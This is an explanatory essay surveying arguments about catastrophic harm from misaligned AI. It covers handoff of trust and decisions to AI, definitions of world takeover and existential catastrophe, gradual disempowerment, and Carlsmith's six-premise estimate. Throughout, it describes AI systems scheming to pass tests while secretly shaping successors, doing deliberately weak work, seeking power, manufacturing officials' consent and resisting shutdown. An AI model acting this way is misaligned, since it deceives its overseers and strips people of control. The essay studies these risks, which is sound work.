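# Catastrophic harms from misaligned AI: world takeover, misaligned successors and lasting damage to human judgement

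## Handing power to AI systems, and what counts as a catastrophe

People already let AI systems write software and do other work that nobody checks line by line. As the systems become more capable, people may entrust them with larger tasks, such as running AI research, advising governments, or deciding how to keep the next generation of AI safe. If the systems turn out to have aims that people would reject, the damage could be permanent. Writers on AI safety particularly worry that the systems could seize power over the world, build successors that nobody can trust, or become so persuasive that people can no longer tell what is true.

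Nobody has observed any of these harms. The case for worrying about them rests largely on argument about systems that do not yet exist, and much of that argument depends on what its terms mean.

### Misalignment, misuse and honest error

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts on dispositions, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI can also do harm without being misaligned. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design the safety training for its next model. If an executive orders the system to give the new model a secret loyalty to him, and it complies, that is misuse, because the system did what its user wanted and the fault is his. If the system tries its best but gets the design wrong because the problem is too hard for it, that is honest error. If it could have done the job well but turns in work that only looks good to the people grading it,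 the system is misaligned, even though it has no plan against anyone.

Scheming is a type of misalignment in which a system hides its aims while it works towards power for itself. In the example, a scheming system would pass every test and secretly train the new model to serve the schemer's ends. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting this because a schemer has good reason to behave well when tested. Market pressure does not remove schemers either. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) that a schemer waiting for its chance looks as good to a customer as any other system, and possibly better.

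The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Greenblatt notes that when a system does poor work on a hard problem, it can be unclear whether it failed to apply an ability or never had it, so the line between misalignment and error is sometimes a matter of convention. Misuse can also cause misalignment. An outsider can give a system aims its developers would reject by tampering with its training data, or by hijacking it with a malicious input after testing has finished.

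### Two kinds of handoff

The harm a misaligned AI system can do is limited as long as people can catch its actions and undo them. That limit weakens with handoff, the transfer to AI systems of trust, decisions or both, on matters large enough to shape society's course. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes trust-handoff from decision-handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft he posted for feedback in March 2026. After a trust-handoff, AI systems could take over if they tried, so people rely on their not trying. After a decision-handoff, AI systems in practice make the important decisions, even if people formally approve them.

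Each kind has small and large versions. A programmer makes a small trust-handoff when he lets Anthropic's Claude write most of a codebase, knowing that it could have planted security holes he would never notice. Kokotajlo takes his large example from *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from his group. By September 2027 in the scenario, many thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 write a leading AI company's code, help run its network security and advise its leadership. They have also begun to design and align their own successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it is not, it may end up controlling the whole world.

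The programmer hands over decisions on a small scale when he stops choosing how his program is laid out and accepts whatever Claude suggests, unless the suggestion looks insane at a glance. In the scenario, a larger handover happens in July 2028. A system called Safer-4 obeys a human Oversight Committee, as instructed, and negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart by itself. The committee doesn't object, because every time it objected before, the system patiently explained why the committee was wrong, and the committee agreed.

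Formal authority is therefore a poor guide to who decides. Kokotajlo compares the situation to that of a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban the new religion or reform its taxes should study the Vizier's mind and ignore the king's.

Decision-handoff can happen without trust-handoff. People might let AI systems make all the big decisions while human monitors and other AI systems constrain them so tightly that no takeover attempt could succeed. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine, so he expects decision-handoff to come after trust-handoff, possibly long after. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which the systems seize the world, the point of no return falls around September 2027, yet for at least several months afterwards executives and politicians keep debating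 what to do and giving orders, which the systems obey. The story isn't evidence about dates, but it shows how people could lose control while still appearing to have it.

Decision-handoff also requires more of the systems. Kokotajlo compares it to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest, follow every order and leave quietly if dismissed, but still be the wrong choice because her values or appetite for risk would take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. Likewise, an AI system could be safe to trust with the power to take over but still be a bad choice to steer society. Kokotajlo guesses, without confidence, that the people in charge of AI programmes will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. For a time, AI systems would then be able to seize the world, while the need for human approval still slowed them down on problems they could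 solve better than humans.

The best objection to this came from a commenter who posts as Onni. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet the board spends little time watching them. Similarly, a society's workers could expropriate its shareholders tomorrow if they all coordinated. By Kokotajlo's definition, the shareholders have therefore made a trust-handoff to the working class, which is an odd description of an ordinary economy. Onni also objected that the definition doesn't state where handoff begins, so nobody could ever show that a forecast of trust-handoff by a given date was wrong. Kokotajlo liked the comparison with workers, admitted that it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his terms, and asked for better ones. Onni suggested measuring how much oversight people keep, how carefully they have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated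 in one AI system rather than spread among many competing ones.

The objection is strong against the widest use of the term "trust-handoff". Kokotajlo applies it even when diverse systems from rival companies all monitor one another and could prevail only by colluding, and that does resemble a society's dependence on its workers. The objection is much weaker against Agent-4. Shareholders are protected because millions of people with separate interests would have to turn on them together, and thousands of copies of a single model may not face that obstacle. Kokotajlo himself says that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, and Onni's measures are a reasonable way to measure the degree.

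A handoff fails when the AI systems, or systems they build, go on to cause a catastrophe, but it is not itself a catastrophe. It may also be temporary. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) gives several reasons why AI systems might hand decisions back. They might have finished the limited job that people gave them, find that they cannot make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability, or discover that they are misaligned and be honest enough to act on it.

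### Full deference

Greenblatt is concerned with the far end of the scale, which he calls full deference. At that point, the AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage outside dangers, and make the strategic decisions. People are trusting the systems with everything and no longer have control, meaning safeguards that would hold even if the systems were badly misaligned.

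Greenblatt thinks a developer would defer to its AI systems mostly because of time pressure. As AI systems improve, a developer that insists on human decisions falls behind those that do not, and beyond some level of capability control stops being feasible. A developer that doubts its own systems may also believe that the next company to reach the same point would do worse. Greenblatt accepts that, with little enough time left, it could make sense as a last resort to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. He adds that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time for safety work would be far better. He also states, without arguing for it in the post, that rushed deference is likely the best strategy available if no more time can be had. Kokotajlo resisted this reasoning when Greenblatt put it to him in the comments on his draft, replying that people will probably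 trust untrustworthy systems but that this does not make it reasonable to do so. But he had already allowed that the alternatives might be worse, and he thought that the two of them did not disagree much in substance.

If developers do defer to AI systems, Greenblatt wants those systems to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, at about the level of top human experts. Such systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme than smarter ones, and they might already run more than thirty times as fast as a person. The systems can then decide whether to build anything more capable.

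In a comment on Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt listed three conditions the systems must meet for the handoff to go well. They must be wise and competent at open-ended tasks whose results are extremely hard to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy. They must actually be trying to do what people want on those tasks. And they must seek little or no power for their own ends. A system that isn't competent enough makes honest errors, while one that isn't really trying is misaligned without being a schemer. Greenblatt suspects that competence and effort may be larger obstacles in practice than power-seeking, though in his longer post this depends on who is deferring to the systems. He thinks that on the default course, somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming, but that for a careful developer with months available,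 most of the remaining risk is scheming.

The conditions have to hold for a long time and at great scale. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months at perhaps fifty times human speed, the equivalent of a decade or two of human work, with almost no human interference. During that time the systems must keep ahead of outside dangers, including rival AI projects, terrorists and foreign adversaries. They must accept correction and shutdown from whoever is officially in charge, and leave long-run choices about how Earth should be governed to humans. They must also make each later generation better than the last, a self-reinforcing condition that Greenblatt calls the basin of good deference.

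Nobody can rehearse handing power to AI systems, because any test has to be smaller and safer than the real thing, and some of the most important steps, such as building a smarter AI system, are too dangerous to try out. Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over them, say a month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. His estimate also depends mostly on that good start, and how to achieve it is the problem the rest of his post tries to solve.

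### Existential catastrophe and irreversibility

The standard account of the worst kind of catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life that originated on Earth prematurely, or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out. "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures," Ord writes. An existential catastrophe is therefore an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth, even if people survive.

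These events differ from other disasters because they are permanent. Ord excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because humanity could recover from them. Bostrom includes a future where humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He uses "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value is ever realised, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. One of his examples is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people. It might be rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

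Lock-in usually means a situation that the people living in it can no longer change. It need not be bad. Kokotajlo mentions an agreement between the United States and China to respect each other's sovereignty permanently, enforced by AI systems. Many people would welcome that lock-in. A catastrophe is existential only if it leaves people in a situation that they cannot escape and that is worth far less than what they could otherwise have had.

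The number of deaths is also a separate matter. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends human history, nearly all of which may still be to come. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time, for the billion years or so that it may remain habitable, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

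A war could therefore kill billions without being an existential catastrophe, while an AI takeover could be one even if nobody was hurt. AI systems that seized all power and kept everyone comfortable might still leave humanity with only a small fraction of the future it could have had.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if AI replaced humanity, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the replacements had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Even AI systems that felt nothing might go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Calling a takeover an existential catastrophe therefore needs an argument beyond showing that the takeover happened.

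Greaves also sees a problem with the word "permanent". Just after a takeover, nobody could be certain that it would last, since there is always some chance that the new regime will fall. If a catastrophe counts as existential only when most of the future's value actually disappears, nobody can be sure at the time that one has occurred. An alternative is to define existential catastrophe by expected value, so that an event qualifies if it makes the future far worse on a reasonable weighing of the possibilities. This definition is more useful for decisions about handoff, because people have to make those decisions before they know the result.

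Not everyone accepts that the loss of future lives is a great evil. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews brings up the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. Someone who holds this view may see a peaceful extinction as no loss, or even as good, but a permanent dystopia as terrible. The reviewer concludes that preventing dystopia has wider support across ethical theories than preventing extinction, and that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the danger from AI than from other sources. So even a reader who cares little about unborn generations has a reason to care what AI systems would do with power that nobody could take back.

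### The three outcomes

World takeover means misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power without a fair exchange with humans. A successor system is one designed, trained or aligned mainly by earlier AI systems. In this field, epistemics means the habits, skills and institutions by which people form beliefs and correct mistaken ones. The fear is that superhuman persuasion, which is more effective than anything the best human persuaders can manage, could ruin them.

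| Outcome | What people lose | Who holds power afterwards | Must the AI intend it? | When the loss becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World takeover | Control over their own future | The misaligned AI systems | Yes, in that the systems must act to gain power; they need not wish anyone harm | When people can no longer take power back, which may be well before they notice |
| Misaligned successor systems | The ability to rely on each new generation of AI | Perhaps people at first; later it depends on what the successors do | No; an AI system can build a misaligned successor by design or by mistake | When nobody can correct or replace the successors any longer |
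| Lasting damage to human judgement | The ability to tell what is true and to correct mistakes | Possibly people, at least on paper | No; it could be a strategy or a side effect | When too little sound judgement is left to notice the damage and repair it |

The three rows describe different kinds of things. A takeover is an end state, while a misaligned successor is a step that can lead to a takeover, to a gradual decline into a poor future that no system planned, or, if people catch the fault in time, to a difficult repair. Damage to human judgement can be a harm in itself or a means to takeover, if AI systems gain power by persuading people. A single course of events could include all three, so anyone who adds up their probabilities has to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

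Lasting damage to human judgement also fits the definition of a catastrophe. Bostrom argues that humanity may not yet know which futures are best, so its ability to recognise value and steer accordingly is worth protecting. He lists sounder judgement than humanity has now and uncorrupted values among the things it needs on the way. People who had lost these for good would be unable to correct their other mistakes, even if they kept every office and every vote. One commenter on Kokotajlo's draft imagined a president who makes all his own decisions from briefings written by Agent-4, and called this "decision handoff in disguise".

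AI systems in positions of trust could also ruin the future without a takeover, and Greenblatt lists several fatal mistakes that are not in the table. The systems might make hasty and wrong commitments for humanity, or give bad advice about how to divide up resources over the very long run. They might mishandle acausal trade, a speculative kind of cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can predict one another's reasoning. They might fail to prevent vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of the universe, or the launch of "locust probes", self-copying spacecraft that would consume whatever they reached. Several of these are remote possibilities, and even a well-meaning system could make any of these mistakes.

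Other dangers do not depend on a mistake by AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against the common view that humanity will be permanently disempowered if alignment fails and able to solve all its other problems if alignment succeeds. The paper lists AI takeover and damage to society's shared knowledge alongside new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. It also lists takeover by humans, because a superintelligent system that did exactly what its owner wished could give that person the same unbreakable control over the world that people fear AI will take.

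## What counts as a world takeover

A single AI system that commanded every army, factory and government on Earth against everyone's will would clearly have taken over the world. Less complete cases are harder to classify, and "disempowerment", the usual word for what happens to people in them, is vague. The philosopher Leonard Dung, replying to a critic of his paper *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, agreed that he could have explained the notion more clearly. The definition also determines which futures a probability of takeover covers, so two forecasters can give very different numbers even if they agree about what will happen.

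### Three definitions

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt defines a takeover fairly narrowly, as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. The systems must have ended up egregiously violating their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans may be controlling them. He excludes power that the systems got by paying or trading with humans, provided that they largely kept their side of the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as computer emulations of people's minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

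Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) treats takeover as one step in a longer argument. He imagines AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives. At one step, they do more than a trillion dollars of damage, which the world might survive and correct. At the next, their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. The claim that this would be an existential catastrophe is a separate step, so someone who expected AI systems to rule well could accept that a takeover was coming but deny that it would be a disaster.

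The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Most of the paper is about disempowerment, because AI systems could gain power without humans losing any. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do more, but her patients gain too. Power over people, however, always requires someone to be subject to it.

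Bales then describes three ways in which humans could lose out:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build good lives.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

He notes that most discussion of AI takeover is about disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation, since people might live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer steer.

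Only Carlsmith requires the loss to be permanent. Greenblatt requires AI systems to gain effectively all power, while Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree. Greenblatt is also the only one to explicitly exclude power gained through honest deals. Carlsmith thinks an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. All of them require at least some AI systems to seek power, but none requires a single system or a shared plan.

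### Six hard cases

Some verdicts in the table are explicit in the texts, such as Greenblatt's exclusion of honest trade. The others come from applying each writer's wording to the case.

| Case | Greenblatt | Carlsmith | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems grow rich by honest trade until humans own little | No | Yes, if the systems sought power in unintended ways and people cannot recover it | Doubtful; people may lose influence, but it is unclear that anyone seized it |
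| Humans keep every office but always approve what the AI proposes | Only if misaligned systems have seized the real power | Only if the systems sought this in unintended ways and people cannot reverse it | Only if the systems actively took control |
| A human faction rules through obedient AI | No | No | No |
| Rival AI systems divide the world | Yes, if they are misaligned and seized it | Yes, if the loss is unintended and permanent | Yes, if they seized it |
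| An AI takes power and governs humans kindly | Yes, if it is misaligned | Yes, if its rule is unintended and permanent | Yes, through disenfranchisement |
| An AI holds one country for ten years and people then remove it | No | No | No, though its citizens lose power for a time |

The definitions differ most over whether gaining control through honest trade counts as a takeover, and some people would like AI systems to be able to trade. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a proposal to give AI agents the autonomy they ask for and, in the long run, many of the legal rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. If AI systems in such a world ended up owning nearly everything, Greenblatt would not call it a takeover. Bales points out that nations sometimes use war and sometimes use trade to get what other nations produce, and that war harms even the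 winner. But trade can also be a way to wield power, and he mentions critics who make this complaint about China's Belt and Road Initiative.

Greenblatt's test is whether the AI systems largely kept their promises. This is not quite enough, because a system could keep every promise to people it had misled about the value of what they were selling. A fair exchange also requires that people understood what they were giving up and could have refused.

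The officials who approve everything are in the position of the child king with his Vizier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Whether the officials have lost power therefore depends on what would happen if they said no. If the system would obey, they have handed off decisions but can still take them back. If it would ignore them, or if the country could no longer run without it, they have lost power even though they still sign the laws.

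Officials might also never want to say no to an AI system, because it has shaped what they believe. Bales says in a footnote that this would not be disenfranchisement in his sense, though it raises similar issues. That distinction is hard to defend, because officials have no more influence over the result when a system gets their consent by shaping their beliefs than when it ignores their refusal.

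All three definitions exclude a human faction that rules through obedient AI, because the AI is doing what its masters want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares this outcome with an AI takeover. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the anarchy between nations with a hierarchy under its control. If the AI escaped control, it "might itself become the hierarch". The people at the bottom might notice little difference. If the faction's AI is scheming, the faction might also be wrong about who is in charge.

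A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if a random billionaire took control of Earth through obedient AI and killed almost everyone who did not share his ideology. A definition of takeover needs to distinguish this case from rule by AI without implying that the billionaire's world is safe.

Rival AI systems can take over the world without cooperating. Carlsmith observes that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. Bales notes that people could ally with some AI systems against others. Competition might therefore help people for a while, but not if the systems settled everything important among themselves.

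An AI that rules kindly has still taken over if people did not agree to its rule. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power to help them. An AI that seized power would lack people's consent, however good its intentions. Bales also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that the ability to control people can amount to domination, even if the ruler never uses it. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right for humanity, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with understanding.

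People might also become unable to end the rule of a benevolent AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests, while people still gradually lose skills such as critical thinking, decision-making and even social care. A population like that would no longer know how to govern itself, even if nobody forbade it.

The AI system that holds one country for ten years does not meet any of the three definitions, because it never has more than a fraction of the world's power. If it held the whole world for ten years, that would be a takeover under Greenblatt's and Bales's definitions, but not under Carlsmith's. Bales also considers an AI system that disempowers people only until it no longer needs their labour or fears their resistance, and then leaves them alone. Greaves's objection to the word "permanent" applies here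 too.

It is also hard to say how much power AI systems must gain before it counts as a takeover. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People could flourish on Earth but would have no say in most of what happened elsewhere. Bales calls this disenfranchisement but leaves open whether it is also disempowerment. On Greenblatt's definition, it would probably be a takeover if the AI systems had seized their share. He estimates that preserving Earth for humans would take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Carlsmith might say that humans in this world share power rather than lose it entirely. But he doubts that such arrangements would be stable, because AI systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to acquire more power.

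### Gradual disempowerment

The hardest case to classify is one in which no one seizes control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control of civilisation through ordinary competition, even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve human interests partly because people push them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, cultures and states need people to function. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that could replace people in nearly every role would remove that dependence, and would also make votes and boycotts less effective.

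In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product, and labour's share of the economy has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. The economy therefore depends on people for most of its production and most of its spending. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn money, and she has the money to buy it because somebody pays for her work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, but AI might do the complex ones better than people too.

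Firms that insisted on careful human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would weaken people's position before AI could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

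Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might grow richer, living on investments or state payments, while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. In the absolute case, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI systems had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it therefore tended to disappear with them. This has limited terrible ideologies but never prevented them. If AI systems came to write, choose and pass on most of what people read and watch, an idea could spread without helping any human community to survive. AI could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people could learn to resist the harmful ones.

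Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 a volatile character called Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later AI models. People could then get an unrelated model, Llama 3.1, to behave similarly with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The episode shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI model to another through human culture, but it is far from showing that culture can function without humans.

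States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need is a major reason governments have educated their populations and extended political rights. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments depend less on taxes, they can be less responsive to their citizens. But even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who might refuse an order or let him be overthrown.

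AI could remove this last restraint by doing the work of the security forces and predicting unrest. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was. The comparison with rentier states supports the direction of the argument but can't show how far the process would go, because no state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

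Using one of these systems to repair another could make things worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more people.

All of this can happen without any AI planning it. A company adopts AI to cut costs, a government adopts it to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person finds an AI companion more patient than other people. Each system may do exactly what its user asked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues similarly that AI would gain power in armies because a modern force without it would be outmatched. Over time, switching the systems off would endanger a country's security and its people's livelihoods.

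The process could begin before AI systems work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while producing work that reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values even with a human involved in every task. The study proposes this as a possible mechanism and does not claim to have observed it across society.

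Gradual disempowerment could therefore leave people in the same position as a takeover would, without being one. Bales mentions a world that AI has made too complex for humans to steer, but he sets it aside as a different route to disempowerment. Greenblatt's definition excludes gradual disempowerment because nobody seizes power. Carlsmith's could include it if AI systems sought power in unintended ways during the process, but not if they only did as people asked. The two dangers may still be connected. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author admitted that the paper had not fully explained the relationship, and said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made takeover more likely.

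### Replies to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of AI systems even if they own them and can give them new instructions, because the systems' work may be too fast, large and complex to oversee, and because cautious owners will lose to less cautious ones. They also cite the writer Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that owning wealth doesn't guarantee keeping power, but it gives less support to the claim that all human owners would lose to AI, because the aristocrats lost to other people.

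*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned systems might give them more effective control over events. This is a fair objection to treating every handoff as a loss, but it is weaker against the paper's central argument, because a system can be aligned with the company that runs it and still contribute to a society that serves nobody. The objection answers that argument only if AI systems help people act on their shared interests as well as carry out their separate instructions.

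One question in the same response is whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, since economic growth, falling crime and efficient public services could hide people's loss of influence. They propose measuring that loss directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also discuss taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but regard such limits as stopgaps, because a country that imposed them alone would fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that people will fail, since they would still hold most of the power early on and could use AI to help find one.

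*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges a different premise, that AI progress will continue without interruption, which it argues Kulveit and colleagues share with other writers on gradual collapse. Their argument does not need sudden jumps in capability, but it does need AI to become a better substitute for people across most of society. If progress stopped well short of that, people would keep their economic and political importance, while a temporary halt would only give them more time.

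Estimates of the risk from gradual disempowerment vary widely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such risks are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and researchers don't yet have a measurement that could show which is more accurate.

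### What a workable definition must include

A definition of world takeover has to specify who ends up with power and how much they have. It should require that power goes to AI systems that no human group commands, whether there is one system or many and whether or not they share a plan. "Effectively all" power is a reasonable threshold, as long as the writer makes clear whether this means power over Earth or over everything that civilisation might eventually reach.

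The systems must have gained their power by acting in ways that people did not intend or knowingly accept. This includes power gained through force, fraud or manufactured consent. It excludes power gained through fair trade or a handoff that people knowingly chose. It also excludes gradual disempowerment, unless AI systems contributed to it in pursuit of power.

Finally, people must have no realistic way to take power back, judged by what anyone could reasonably know at the time. A world regime that collapsed unexpectedly after ten years would therefore still count as a takeover. The definition should not depend on whether the AI systems ruled kindly, because that would assume an answer to the question of how bad a takeover would be.

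## The argument that misaligned AI would take over, step by step

For a misaligned AI system to take over, somebody has to build a system capable of it, people have to put that system to use, it has to try to gain power, and the attempt has to work. In 2021, Carlsmith arranged these steps into six premises and gave each a probability, so anyone who disagrees with his conclusion can say which premise they doubt.

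### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He asks what will happen by 2070 because he and many of his readers should still be alive then to see whether he was right.

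| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
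| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith can multiply the figures because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He doesn't think any single step is very unlikely. The total is low because all six things have to happen.

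His first figure is a forecast of AI progress. On the second premise, he leaves a 20 per cent chance that people won't have much need for such systems, perhaps because collections of narrow tools could do the same work.

Carlsmith found the third premise harder to assess. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and its developers have some control over those. He thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system must also look good enough for somebody to use it, and he is unsure how often that will happen when people are watching for deception.

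On the fourth premise, he expects people to see smaller failures first, and he thinks companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But some developers will be much less careful than others, and their rivals will feel pressure to keep up. He estimates that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Even after damage on that scale, he thinks humanity is more likely than not to avoid losing all its power.

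Carlsmith admits that multiplying a long chain of probabilities can mislead. People may set the later figures too low because they don't fully imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true. They are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to push the total down. He tried compressing the argument into three premises and still got about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to thinking in six. With low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also had reasons to suspect that he was too worried. Most people he discusses the subject with are worried too, and he has a general sense that such specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

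In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note announcing the change doesn't include new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had come to think more likely.

Carlsmith invites readers to use their own numbers. Someone who thinks such systems already exist, or soon will, can set the first premise to 100 per cent, and his other original figures then give about 8 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the third premise, about how hard it is to make these systems safe, and the fifth, about whether people could stop a power grab that had already done enormous damage.

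### Why many different goals might lead to power

The third and fourth premises usually rest on a claim called instrumental convergence. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. If they are right, people can predict some of what an intelligent system will do without knowing its final goal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. A system will also do better at its present goal if nobody changes that goal, and if it has more computing power, information and money, which are forms of power.

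In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney says the argument needs three premises besides its claim about power: that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good goals, that developers would find it hard to be sure before release that they had trained out a system's tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman system with that tendency would be a catastrophic danger. Tarsney defends only the claim about power, and says he isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

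Tarsney tries to make this claim precise. In his model, an AI system moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the system always follows the strategy with the highest expected value. Because we don't know the system's goals, he draws the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if a system with random values would be more likely than not to pursue it.

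Tarsney shows that power passes this test on several definitions, but also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, if one option would bring a system great wealth and another great scientific knowledge, it may be impossible to say which gives it more power without knowing what the system wants.

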